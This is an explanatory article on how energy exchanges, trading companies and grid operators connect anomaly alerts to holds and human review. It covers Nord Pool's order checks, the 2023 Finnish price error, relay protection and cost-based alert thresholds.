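# Human review of AI anomaly alerts that halt energy transactions

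## What a review gate is and where energy systems use one

A review gate is meant to catch a suspect item in an energy system before it has an effect that nobody can undo. The item may be an order to buy or sell electricity, a calculated price, a payment, or an instruction to equipment. A program called an anomaly detector scores how unusual the item is and raises an alert when the score passes a set level. The gate then either stops the item for a while (a hold) or asks a person whether to stop it. A gate also has a time limit and a default action, which is what happens to the item if nobody decides in time. Some detectors learn from past data and count as AI in the usual sense, but many of those used in energy markets are fixed rules written by people. Evidence about one kind does not automatically apply to the other.

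### One order, from keyboard to auction

*Erroneous orders* (2025), guidance that the Norwegian-based power exchange Nord Pool wrote with companies that trade on it, gives the example of a trader who wants to sell the next day's output from a generating unit. The unit can produce at most 20 megawatts (MW), but the trader types 200 instead of 20.

The company's own trading software has a limit tool, a fixed rule that sets the ceiling at the unit's capacity. The order is 180 MW over the ceiling, and the tool uses that excess as the score. Any score above zero triggers an alert, so the tool flags the order and holds it until the trader confirms it by hand. The trader probably sees the extra zero, cancels the order and enters a new one. If the figure were right, perhaps because the company had added a second unit and nobody had updated the limit, the trader would confirm the order and the tool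 would release it to the exchange.

Suppose the trader confirms the 200 without checking it. Another fixed rule, at the exchange, compares the order with those of earlier days and marks it yellow on the screen. Staff at the exchange's trading desk may phone the company to ask whether it meant 200. They have little time, because orders close at 12:00 Central European Time and results come out at 12:45, according to Nord Pool's *About the Day Ahead Auction in Nordics & Baltics*. If nobody at the company answers, the default is to proceed, and the auction may run with the order in it.

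### The market and the control room behind the order

Electricity is hard to store, so production and consumption have to match at every moment. Energifakta Norge's *The power market*, a Norwegian public guide, describes the chain of markets used to balance them. Most of the volume in the Nordic region trades in the day-ahead market. Sellers state how much they would produce at each price, buyers state how much they would take, and an algorithm finds the price in each area at which the two match, given the capacity of the lines between areas. The most expensive unit still needed sets the price. The auction has offered products for every quarter of an hour since 1 October 2025, the first delivery day under the change described in Nord Pool's *SDAC 15-minute MTU go-live*. More than 300 buyers and sellers place over 2,000 orders a day, according to Nord Pool's *Day-ahead market*. Everyone trading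 in an area gets the same price, so one company's typing error can change what the others pay or earn.

After the auction, companies use the intraday market to correct their positions as forecasts change. Fingrid's *Go live of 15 min intraday cross border trading in the Nordics* explains that trading runs continuously until an hour before the operating hour, and that there are also three auctions a day. The trader who sold 200 MW could buy back 180 MW here, at whatever price others ask.

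The grid operator fixes what remains. Deciding which plants run, and at what output, is called dispatch. In Britain, staff at the national electricity control centre do this, balancing supply and demand around the clock, according to *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* by NESO, the grid operator. They may ask generators to turn up or down, or ask large consumers to change their demand. The Nordic operators have automated much of this. Their fastest reserves respond within about a second of a change in grid frequency, and the slowest take up to 12.5 minutes. Since 2025 even the slowest have started automatically, with manual intervention only in exceptional cases, according to Energifakta Norge. A person has minutes or hours to review a day-ahead order, but cannot review a response that happens within a second.

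Settlement, the final calculation of payments, follows delivery. Elexon's *Imbalance Pricing Guidance* describes how Britain's settlement systems compare what each company contracted with what its meters recorded in every half hour, and charge it for the difference. If the trader never bought back the missing 180 MW, the company would be 180 megawatt-hours short in each hour of delivery. At an imbalance price of, say, €100 per megawatt-hour, that would cost €18,000 an hour.

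Control rooms depend on operational technology. NIST's *operational technology* (2016), an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, defines the term as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. In a power system, these include the computers that read line currents and open circuit breakers. A control command is an instruction to such equipment, such as to open a breaker or change a battery's output. Review gates can cover control commands too, but holding one can be riskier than leaving an order waiting in a database, because the equipment continues in its old state, which may be dangerous.

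### Scores and errors

Engineers train a learned detector on past items, most of them sound, each reduced to a few numbers such as volume, price, hour and the change from the previous day. The detector learns which values and combinations are usual, then scores a new item by how far it lies from them. One common method, k-nearest neighbours, compares a new order with the most similar past ones and gives it a high score if even those differ greatly from it. Other detectors train on examples already labelled normal or anomalous and score a new item by how closely it resembles the anomalous ones. Neither kind of score measures harm, and a power station returning from six months of repairs will submit orders that look very unusual but are correct.

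Rivadeneyra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Neural Network Auditing (ANNA) for Energy Market Settlements*, trained a detector on Californian settlement records to select records for human auditors to examine. They worked with 2.9 million records from an archive of more than 63 million. The detector is a tiny neural network whose only input is the record's standardised amount. Its training reward was +10 for flagging an anomalous record, +1 for passing a normal one, −5 for flagging a normal one and −10 for passing an anomalous one.

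The labels are the study's weak point, because nobody had confirmed which records were wrong. The researchers labelled them by rule, combining a test for amounts more than two standard deviations from the local average with rules of thumb from past audits. This marked 4.99% of the records as anomalous. But a two-standard-deviation test would flag about 4.6% of normally distributed data with no errors in it, so the figure is poor evidence of how many settlements contain mistakes. A network that matches these labels may have learned little more than the rule behind them. Rivadeneyra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and present their results as agreement with the labels rather than as a rate of detected errors.

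The exchange's yellow flag relies on fixed rules rather than machine learning. According to Nord Pool's *Reasonability check tool in Day Ahead Trading UI*, the program compares a weekday order with the previous weekday's and a weekend order with the previous weekend day's. It applies three tests in turn: the absolute difference in volume, the percentage difference, and a comparison based on standard deviation. An order that passes any one of them is not flagged. The program does not account for public holidays, so it compares holiday orders with those from a normal working day and flags more sound orders.

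A yellow flag on a sound order is a false alarm. A miss is a harmful item that gets through because the detector did not flag it or the reviewer let it pass. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, and precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful items. The table applies these terms to an invented day with 2,000 orders, ten of them harmful.

| | Harmful orders | Sound orders | Total |
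|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| No alert | 2 | 1,950 | 1,952 |
| Total | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

The base rate of harmful orders is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%. The detector catches eight of the ten harmful orders and raises a false alarm on only about 2% of the sound ones. Its precision is 8 in 48, or roughly 17%, so five out of six alerts that a reviewer opens are for sound orders. If only one in 2,000 orders were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of about 2%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.5% of the orders in the table correctly. If the reviewer wrongly clears one of the eight flagged harmful orders, three harmful orders reach the auction, including the two that the detector missed.

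Real figures for precision are scarce because someone has to establish which items were harmful. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) used two enforcement cases, though in financial options rather than energy. An early version of its learned detector flagged all the days that regulators had identified as manipulated, with a precision of about 30%. Some of the other 70% of its flags may have been manipulation that no regulator pursued, but a reviewer would still have had to review all of them.

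### Four ways to connect an alert to a stop

In the mildest arrangement, log only, every transaction proceeds and the detector records its alerts for someone to read later. The Californian detector would work this way, as an aid to auditors, as would the machine-learning screen tested on two Italian cartel cases in *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Proz and Huber, 2025). The screen uses patterns in generators' offer prices and signs that they withheld capacity, and it correctly classified up to roughly 95% of tenders where all suppliers presumably took part in the cartel. A regulator can base an investigation on such results but can't use them to undo an auction that has already taken place.

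Under review before hold, an alert prompts a person to check an item, which proceeds unless that person stops it. Nord Pool's yellow flag works this way. The flagged order stays in the order book, and the member may correct it before noon. The Dutch regulator, ACM, suggests that trading companies use a similar automatic warning for orders that deviate greatly from earlier ones. This arrangement rarely obstructs legitimate transactions, but it fails if nobody acts. In November 2023 a company accidentally offered 5,787 MW in Finland at −€500 per megawatt-hour, a price at which the seller pays the buyer. The offer equaled around half of the country's expected generation, and the market price stayed at −€500 for ten hours. Finland reported in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023) that the exchanges did not react during bidding or after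 the results. Nord Pool already had its reasonability check at the time. Norway's energy regulator, NVE-RME, recalls in its *Request for information* (2023) that regulators had heard about the check at a meeting that June.

Under hold before review, the alert stops the item by default, and a person decides whether to release it. The trading company's limit tool works this way when it requires manual confirmation. The risk is that an item stays out because nobody has reviewed it. If a sound 500 MW order is still waiting for confirmation at noon, the auction clears without it, and the price may rise for every buyer in the area. Nord Pool therefore warns its members against offering too little as well as too much.

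The last arrangement is an automatic stop without review. Nord Pool's *Volume limits* describes a ceiling and a floor that every member must set for its own orders. The auction system rejects any order outside these limits and sends the trader a message. The trader can submit a corrected order, and a colleague with special access can change the limit, but nobody reviews the rejected order. This isn't strictly a review gate, though it is often used alongside one. A single order at Nord Pool may be subject to the company's limit tool, the exchange's volume limits and the yellow flag, all of which are fixed rules.

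*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) uses "human in the loop" for a person who reviews outputs at defined points before action, and "human on the loop" for one who monitors and intervenes only in exceptional cases. Hold before review is close to having a human in the loop, and review before hold is close to having a human on the loop. The paper's eighteen interviews concern generative AI in software rather than anomaly alerts, but one interviewee, a consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies, wanted people in the loop from the start and would remove them step by step as confidence grew.

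A reviewer may be judging the transaction, the alert, or both, and these are easy to confuse. When the exchange's desk phones to ask whether the company meant 200 MW, the trader judges the transaction, using information unavailable to any detector about what the company intended. When a control-room engineer asks whether a strange pressure reading comes from a broken sensor, the engineer is judging the alert. A reviewer who clears a yellow flag on a public holiday because they believe the rule always misfires on holidays has not checked the order itself, which could still have an extra zero in it.

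### How far energy companies use AI for such alerts

Nobody seems to have published a count of energy companies whose alerts come from machine-learning detectors. New York may soon have a partial count, because on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told the publication that it uses AI to spot possible equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, also lists anomaly alerts to plant operators, but in a table that mixes established uses with potential ones.

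These alerts concern the condition of equipment and typically lead to an inspection rather than a halted transaction. On the trading side, the Californian and Italian detectors are research projects that ran on historical data. Nord Pool's checks on live orders compare a volume with a limit or with an earlier day's volume.

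## Deciding which transactions and commands may be held

A detector's score contains no information about what happens if an order or command has to wait, so somebody has to decide beforehand which items the gate may hold at all. Five questions about the action settle most cases, whether the detector is a learned one or a fixed rule:

1. Can anyone undo the action afterwards?
2. What does each minute of holding cost?
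3. If the item is harmful, how soon does the harm begin?
4. Who pays if the gate gets it wrong?
5. Is stopping safe in itself?

An action that nobody can undo is a good candidate for a hold, unless a few minutes' delay could cause large losses. If harm begins before a person could read the alert, review comes too late, and the designer has to choose between stopping the action automatically and letting it proceed. Whoever operates the hold may not bear the losses it causes. An exchange that wrongly holds an order loses a small fee, while the member who placed it may lose thousands of euros, so the exchange has little reason to review the order quickly. Some stops also cause harm themselves. After Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel line during a ransomware attack in 2021, filling stations in the south-eastern United States ran dry.

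### Holding a trade does not hold the electricity

A bank that holds a suspicious transfer keeps the money where it is, but holding an electricity trade does not stop the power, because the contract and the power move separately. Elexon's *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner’s Guide* explains that no direct feed runs from a generator to the customers of the supplier that bought its output. Generators put power onto the grid and customers take it off, regardless of the contracts. The supplier then pays for any shortfall at the imbalance price. *IMB Settlements*, from the Irish market operator SEMO, describes this price as representing the cost of keeping the system balanced.

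Suppose a supplier finds that its customers will need 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) more electricity between 18:00 and 19:00 than it has bought. At 17:10 its trader orders that amount on the intraday market at €80 per MWh. The company's detector flags the order as unusually large and holds it. The reviewer is in a meeting and doesn't release the order before the market closes at 17:30. The customers still use the electricity, so the supplier is 100 MWh short and must pay the imbalance price, which turns out to be €280 per MWh.

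- Cost of the purchase as ordered: 100 × €80 = €8,000
- Cost at the imbalance price: 100 × €280 = €28,000
- Cost of the hold: €20,000

The hold changed the price the supplier paid but did not reduce consumption. If the imbalance price had been €60, the supplier would have saved €2,000, but nobody could have known that at 17:10. When a supplier is unexpectedly short on a cold evening, its competitors probably are too, which pushes the imbalance price up. If a wind farm's sale is wrongly held, the farm still generates and has to accept the imbalance price for its output.

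For the first 19 of the 20 minutes, the company risks only a change in the market price, because it can still release the order or buy elsewhere. Almost all of the €20,000 cost comes when the market closes, so the time limit has to end before then. A trader who sees the order stuck may also enter another. If the second order goes through and the reviewer then releases the first, the company has bought 200 MWh. A gate should therefore cancel a held order when the trader replaces it.

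Deadlines differ between markets. The EU's agency for energy regulators, ACER (2025), approved a change that lets companies trade across borders until 30 minutes before delivery instead of 60, though some grid operators have temporary exemptions. HOPS's *European intraday market moves closer to real time with 30-minute gate closure* (2026) reports that the first borders, including the one between Croatia and Slovenia, had switched by mid-January. The later deadline gives reviewers another half-hour, unless traders also place their orders half an hour later. In Britain, companies can notify contracts until the half-hour of delivery begins. Elexon assumes that the volumes it receives are correct, and a company that finds a mistake after the deadline can't correct it unless the settlement process failed.

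### What people can undo afterwards

Deleting a trade from a database is easy. The difficulty is that other people may already have acted on it.

The NEMO Committee's *Trade Recall* (2025) sets out how Europe's power exchanges can recall an intraday trade between members of two different exchanges, and warns that a recall "can never be guaranteed". The trader asks for a recall, and an operator at the trader's exchange checks whether the other exchange permits one. Only three of the 15 exchanges listed do: EPEX, Poland's TGE and Nord Pool's EMCO. The operator has to accept the request within 15 minutes. The trading system then checks whether the cross-border lines have room for the reversal, and the recall fails if they don't. This can easily happen because a sale from Sweden to Germany, for example, makes room for an extra sale in the opposite direction. Once somebody has used that room,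 cancelling the first sale could overload the line. After the 15 minutes, the exchanges can still cancel the trade by a "gentlemen's agreement" if the other exchange allows and confirms this and the lines have room.

A published price is harder to take back because a whole market reacts to it. In November 2023, Finland's electricity price fell to −€500 after Kinect Energy sold power that no power station was going to produce. Kinect blamed an internal system error. A person quoted in Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* said that buyers had "bought something that doesn't exist". Finland feared that generators would shut down in response to the price, leaving the country far short of electricity. It told the Council of the European Union that the exchanges refused to correct the fault.

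Market participants had to correct the error through further trading. Fingrid's *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023) reported that they had been asked to resubmit their positions intraday, and the grid operator hoped that consumers would treat the day as a normal Friday. Nord Pool's *Regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023) encouraged members to trade in the intraday and balancing markets. Kinect had paid €500 to sell each megawatt-hour in the ten hours at −€500, and it bought back its position when intraday offers were around €70–80, so each of those megawatt-hours cost it roughly €575 in total. The generators stayed ready to run, but if participants had been less cooperative, a typing or software error could have caused a shortage. Recalculating the payments the next day would not have replaced the missing output. NVE-RME's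 *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) found that Nord Pool had not breached any legal duty, so a designer can't count on an exchange to undo a bad price.

Mistakes are easiest to correct at the settlement stage. Elexon repeats its calculations four times over 14 months as better meter data arrives, and a later run can correct an earlier payment. Recovering the money is harder if the recipient has gone bankrupt. Companies lodge security against this, but when a company defaults and its security falls short, all the others share the loss in proportion. Holding a payment costs little by comparison, about €137 a day for €1 million at 5% interest. Collateral is an exception, because a company whose collateral arrives late may lose its right to trade.

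### Eight actions and how to connect an alert to each

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the other answers. Another arrangement could be reasonable in a market with different deadlines or correction rules.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of holding, and who pays | When harm begins | Is stopping safe? | Arrangement and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published price | Payments, yes; decisions based on it, no | Low for a few minutes; then all traders | At publication | Yes, briefly | Hold before review, ahead of publication: a wrong price misleads the whole market |
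| Day-ahead order | Freely until noon, rarely afterwards | None until noon; then the trader, and others if the price moves | When the auction runs | Yes, until noon | Hold before review, at the trading company: there is time to check and little chance of correction later |
| Intraday order | Sometimes, if the exchanges agree | The trader: price changes, then imbalance costs | When it finds a match, perhaps at once | Until the market closes | Review before hold, plus a fixed volume limit: a sound order loses value while it waits |
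| Settlement payment | Yes, unless the recipient fails | The recipient: mainly interest | When the money leaves | Usually | Hold before review: waiting costs less than trying to recover a large sum |
| Peer-to-peer trade run by a smart contract | Only if its code allows it | The seller: a small payment arrives late | When the code pays out | Yes, for the payment | Hold before review, on the payment only: the electricity has flowed anyway |
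| Battery setpoint | Partly; a new command can't restore energy already used | The owner, or the grid if it needs the output | Within seconds | Depends on the old setpoint | Automatic stop beyond safe limits: a person may be too slow |
| Planned breaker command | The switching, yes; an injury or outage, no | Crews and customers wait | At once | Usually; not in an emergency | Hold before review: planned work can wait for a check |
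| Protective relay trip | Usually, by closing the breaker again | Everyone connected: damage or a blackout | In a fraction of a second | Blocking the trip is dangerous | Automatic stop without review: no person could react in time |

Intraday orders are difficult to review before holding, because an order that meets a matching offer may execute before anyone has seen the alert. The reviewer can then cancel only the unmatched part and request a recall of the rest. Review before hold therefore needs a hard volume limit that applies first and rejects extreme errors immediately.

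In a peer-to-peer trade, a household with solar panels might sell its surplus power to a neighbour through a smart contract, a program on a shared ledger that pays the seller once a meter has recorded the delivery. If the programmers leave out a way to pause or reverse payments, it may be impossible to add one later. They could have the contract hold each payment for a day and let a reviewer extend the hold. A trade of 2 kilowatt-hours at 20 cents each is worth only 40 cents, so reviewing every flagged trade would waste reviewers' time. The gate should add up the flagged payments to each account and alert a person only when the total is large enough to justify a review.

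A battery follows a setpoint, its target output, until a new one arrives. If it is discharging at 10 megawatts (MW) when the grid has too much power, and the gate holds a command to start charging, the battery keeps discharging and adds to the surplus. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other security agencies, advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them and that AI's false alarms can cause needless downtime. For a battery that responds within seconds, a workable compromise is to have engineers set the safe range in advance and a fixed rule enforce it. CISA also recommends a failsafe that returns the equipment to manual control or older automation when the AI fails.

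### Equipment that waits for a second command

Select-before-operate is a long-standing way for control engineers to make a command wait. The control centre first sends a message that selects a piece of equipment, such as breaker 7, and states the intended action. The substation computer checks the request and replies, but it operates the breaker only when a second message, the operate command, arrives and matches the first.

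DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005), an introduction to a communication protocol used mainly by electric and water companies, lists this sequence beside direct-operate, which skips the selection step. The international standard IEC 61850 offers the same choice. Under that standard, no other device can operate the breaker while it remains selected, according to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*. If the operate command doesn't arrive in time, the selection expires and the breaker stays as it was. Rockwell Automation's *Application Layer settings* limits the wait to a configured number of seconds, and a relay manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *DNP Ethernet Protocol Settings* gives a limit of ten seconds.

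This briefly holds every command without any anomaly detector, and the command does not run unless it is confirmed. It protects against a garbled message, and against a click on the wrong breaker if the operator notices before confirming. It is a weak form of review, though, because the same operator usually sends both messages, and a program can send them almost at once. A second person has to review the command earlier, because ten seconds is too short for a phone call and a longer selection would lock out other operators who might need the breaker. *Supervisory Control* describes checks at the operator's console before any command goes out, including whether the user has authority over the equipment. An anomaly alert fits well there, before the select message.

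### Relays that trip without asking anyone

A protective relay also detects a problem and triggers a stop, but it cannot wait for human review. It measures current and voltage, and when they indicate a fault, such as a short circuit after a lightning strike, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line. The relays discussed here use settings that engineers choose and no machine learning.

*Protection System Reliability* (2009), from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives an example in which the relay and the breaker each need two cycles of the alternating current. At 60 cycles per second, the fault is cleared in about 0.07 seconds. The paper also gives three examples of how long a fault can last before the grid becomes unstable: 9, 20 and 50 cycles, or 0.15, 0.33 and 0.83 seconds. The shortest is for a line at a generating plant. A reviewer who needed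 one second to press a button would be too late in all three.

Some relays do wait before tripping. In another of NERC's examples, a relay delays its trip by 18 cycles, or 0.3 seconds, for a fault at the far end of its line. Such delays give a relay closer to the fault time to trip first, so that the smallest possible part of the network is disconnected. These delays are holds, but other equipment does the checking rather than a person.

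An automatic stop involves no person because it has to be fast, but it also has to be safe. Grid planners ensure this in advance. Under the planning standards that NERC describes, the system must remain stable after losing a single line or other element, without cascading outages or customers losing supply. Few energy companies could say that stopping a pipeline or rejecting the largest order in an auction would be as safe.

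Engineers still have to trade a relay's failures to trip against its mistaken trips. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) defines "dependability" as the certainty that a relay will trip when it should and "security" as the certainty that it won't trip when it shouldn't. A dependability failure is a miss, and a security failure resembles a false alarm. A duplicate relay makes a miss less likely, but it can also trip by mistake.

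Both kinds of error occur in practice. *NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of reported relay errors. WECC, which monitors reliability on the western North American grid, reported an error rate of 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025, which it considered favourable. In six of the errors, a relay tripped slowly or not at all during a fault. WECC considers these more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the grid until more distant equipment clears it.

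Incorrect settings were the most common cause that quarter, with 17 cases. People influence what a relay does by choosing its settings beforehand and investigating what went wrong afterwards. A learned detector in the same position would face the same deadline, and CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of such equipment. The detector's owner would also have to establish its error rates before connecting it to a breaker.

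### Holding only part of an item

A gate can often let the ordinary part of an item proceed and hold the rest, which reduces the loss from holding a sound item or releasing a mistaken one. Suppose the supplier that ordered 100 MWh in the earlier example has never ordered more than 60 MWh for that hour. The gate could release 60 MWh and hold 40. If the order is sound and the market closes before anyone reviews it, the company buys only 40 MWh at the imbalance price, and the hold costs €8,000 instead of €20,000. If the trader meant to type 10, the company ends up with 50 MWh too many instead of 90.

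Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee payment, already use similar fixed limits. The European clearing house ECC sets a maximum amount or quantity that a participant may trade in a given product and period (ECC, 2026). Its manual also provides for an emergency stop of a member, which is much less selective. But some orders can't usefully be split. If a power station can't run below 50 MW, its owner can't use a 20 MW portion of an order and would rather have the gate hold the whole order or none of it.

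For equipment, the equivalent is a capped setpoint. If a command would raise a battery's output from 2 MW to 10 MW, the gate might allow 5 MW and hold the rest for an operator to review. This is safe only if 5 MW is a sensible operating state. If one command discharges a battery and another charges a second battery by the same amount, capping only one creates an imbalance that the two commands together would not have caused, so the gate needs to treat them as a pair.

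The parties can also let a trade execute and delay only the payment. The buyer keeps its contracted volume, so the hold does not expose it to the imbalance price, and a reviewer has days to look for fraud or a wrong price. However, the seller has delivered electricity without being paid and bears the risk that the buyer defaults in the meantime, unless a clearing house guarantees payment. The delay also does not help if the volume was wrong, because the grid operator has to deal with that error at the hour of delivery.

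## Setting the alert threshold from the cost of each error

Once a company knows which items its gate may hold, it has to decide how suspicious an item must look before the gate holds it. A low threshold catches more harmful items but also delays more sound ones. The best threshold depends on what each error costs, and a company can calculate it from six numbers. The calculation is the same for a learned detector and a fixed rule.

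### The cost of passing, stopping and reviewing

When a detector flags an order, the gate can let it pass, stop it outright, or hold it while a person checks it. The cheapest choice depends on these quantities:

- p: the probability that the flagged item is harmful
- L: the loss if a harmful item proceeds
- H: the cost of stopping a sound item
- c: the cost of a review, including the delay
- h: the reviewer's hit rate, meaning the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops
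- f: the reviewer's false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly stops

Passing the item costs pL on average, because the loss occurs only if the item is harmful. Stopping it costs (1 − p)H, because a stop does damage only if the item was sound. A review costs c every time. The reviewer also clears some harmful items, which adds p(1 − h)L, and stops some sound ones, which adds (1 − p)fH:

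cost of review = c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fH

Suppose L is €1,000,000 and c is €500. H is €20,000, the amount the wrongly held purchase cost the supplier in the earlier example. Suppose also that the reviewer stops 90% of harmful orders and 5% of sound ones. Later sections report the rates people achieve in practice.

| Probability that the order is harmful | Pass | Review | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
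| 0.1% | €1,000 | €1,599 | €19,980 |
| 1% | €10,000 | €2,490 | €19,800 |
| 30% | €300,000 | €31,200 | €14,000 |

An order with a 0.1% chance of being harmful isn't worth reviewing. At 1%, review is by far the cheapest option. At 30%, stopping every order without review costs less than having a reviewer who clears one harmful order in ten.

### The zone where review is cheapest

Review starts to pay at the value of p where it costs the same as passing:

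c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fH = pL

Collecting the terms that contain p gives c + fH = p(hL + fH), so the lower limit is

p = (c + fH) / (hL + fH)

The upper limit is the point where review costs the same as stopping, c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fH = (1 − p)H, which gives

p = ((1 − f)H − c) / ((1 − f)H + (1 − h)L)

With the figures above, the zone runs from 0.17% to 15.5%. Without a reviewer, stopping an order would have a lower expected cost than letting it through whenever pL exceeded (1 − p)H, that is, when p was above H/(L + H), or 1.96%. With a reviewer, the gate can also act on orders with a probability between 0.17% and 1.96%, which it would otherwise have to let through, and it no longer needs to stop every order between 1.96% and 15.5%.

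Doctors face the same choice between treating a patient, testing first and doing nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two such limits. Under this approach, doctors give no treatment below the lower limit, test between the two limits, and treat without testing above the upper limit.

A worse reviewer narrows the zone. If the hit rate falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the zone shrinks to between 0.37% and 3.0%. Most of the shrinkage is at the top, because a reviewer who clears 60% of harmful orders shouldn't decide on orders that are quite likely to be harmful. The zone disappears when its two limits meet, so review can pay only if

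h − f > c/H + c/L

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0255. A reviewer who stops orders at random stops harmful and sound orders at the same rate, so h equals f and the review has no value. The good reviewer, with a hit rate of 0.9, would be worth consulting on some orders as long as a review cost less than about €16,700.

These figures also depend on how the company connects alerts to holds. Under hold before review, c includes whatever the order loses by waiting. Under review before hold, a sound order loses nothing by waiting, but h falls because some harmful orders take effect before the reviewer reaches them. The value of h should also include losses to other companies, or an exchange would set it far too low and stop too many orders.

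### One harmful order in 100,000

A hypothetical trading platform receives 100,000 orders a day, one of them harmful. Its detector's sensitive setting catches 95% of harmful orders and flags 1% of sound ones, while its strict setting catches 80% and flags 0.1%. The sensitive setting would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch an average of 0.95 harmful orders. Its precision is therefore 0.095%, below the 0.17% at which review becomes worthwhile. The strict setting's precision is 0.79%, which is within the review zone.

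The table shows the average daily cost if the reviewer checks every alert.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,001 | 101 |
| Precision | 0.095% | 0.79% |
| Cost of the reviews | €500,000 | €50,000 |
| Sound orders that the reviewer stops | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |
| Harmful orders that the detector misses | €50,000 | €200,000 |
| Harmful orders that the reviewer clears | €95,000 | €80,000 |
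| Total | €1,645,000 | €430,000 |

Without a gate, the platform would lose €1,000,000 a day. The strict setting cuts that loss by €570,000. The sensitive setting catches more harmful orders but leaves the platform €645,000 worse off than with no gate, mainly because the reviewer wrongly stops about 50 sound orders a day.

Catching more harmful orders would not make the sensitive setting worthwhile. At this base rate, review is worthwhile only if an alert is at least 167 times as likely on a harmful order as on a sound one. A detector that flags 1% of sound orders reaches a ratio of at most 100, even if it catches every harmful order. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise argued that when attacks on computer networks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. *Intrusion-Detection Policies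 for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Average precision can also hide a bad threshold. If the two settings belong to the same detector, the sensitive one raises the same 101 alerts as the strict one, plus 900 more. Those extra alerts contain 0.15 harmful orders a day, or about one per 6,000 alerts. A platform that only looked at averages might loosen its threshold until average precision fell to 0.17%, and by then it would be reviewing many alerts that cost more than they save. It should stop loosening the threshold at the score where the next alert has a 0.17% chance of being harmful.

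Some utilities achieve far higher precision when they look for stolen electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) collects figures on them. CenterPoint, in Texas, investigates about 3,000 potential thefts a month, and roughly 50% to 60% of its field visits confirm one. Endesa, in Spain, finds theft in half of the inspections that it targets with AI. A software vendor for the Canadian utility BC Hydro advertises more than 80%, but its figure includes unmetered consumption and errors in the company's own data. Theft usually goes on for months, so evidence can build up before an inspection, whereas a detector has much less evidence about an order that must reach an auction by noon.

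### Turning a score into a probability

The formulas use p, the probability that an order is harmful, but a detector's score usually isn't that probability, even if the software prints it as a percentage. Engineers often train detectors on data with a much higher share of harmful orders than the market has, because a model learns little from one case in 100,000. Suppose that half the training orders were harmful and that a score of 0.9 was correct for that mixture. The odds that an order with that score was harmful were then nine to one. If only one order in 100,000 is harmful in the market, the same evidence gives odds of nine to 99,999, or a probability of 0.009%, which is far too low to justify a review.

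Calibration converts a score into the probability that an item with that score is harmful. One method is isotonic regression, which *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies to network traffic. The engineer calculates the share of past items that were harmful at each score, and requires that share never to fall as the score rises. If 20 of 10,000 past orders with scores around 0.85 were harmful, a new order with that score gets a p of 0.2% and just qualifies for review. In that study, calibration made it possible to lower the threshold for one rare type of web attack to 0.30, which raised the share caught from 40% to 64%.

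*Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) ranked network alerts by the scores of Isolation Forest, a common anomaly detector whose scores are not attack probabilities. The ranking broke down when it used only the scores, even after they were rescaled, but remained stable when it also used the severity of each alert. This is a reason for an energy company to estimate L separately for each order, since a 500 MW order with a modest score may deserve a review more than a 1 MW order with a high one.

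The best energy example of calibration is the simulation in *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026), which models a rural grid run by three programs. One forecasts consumption and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and the third, a small language model, controls the batteries and curtails renewable output. A learned detector compares the programs' messages with measurements and the physics of the grid. Software corrects whatever the detector flags, without a human reviewer.

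Bahi and Masrur wanted the detector to flag 5% of sound values. They compared each new score with the scores of known sound values, and flagged it if no more than 5% of those were as high. During periods without injected errors, this method had a false-alarm rate of 5.07%. The rate was 0.00% with a threshold on the detector's raw output, read as a probability, and 0.9% with a standard test that assumes normally distributed noise. A threshold that is much stricter than intended raises fewer false alarms but also misses more errors.

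They also found that a single calibration doesn't work for every kind of value. When they pooled six kinds, such as voltages and battery settings, the overall false-alarm rate was exactly 5%, but the rates for individual kinds ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. Calibrating each kind separately narrowed the range to 4.8–7.7%. A trading company would have the same problem if it calibrated wind farms and gas plants together.

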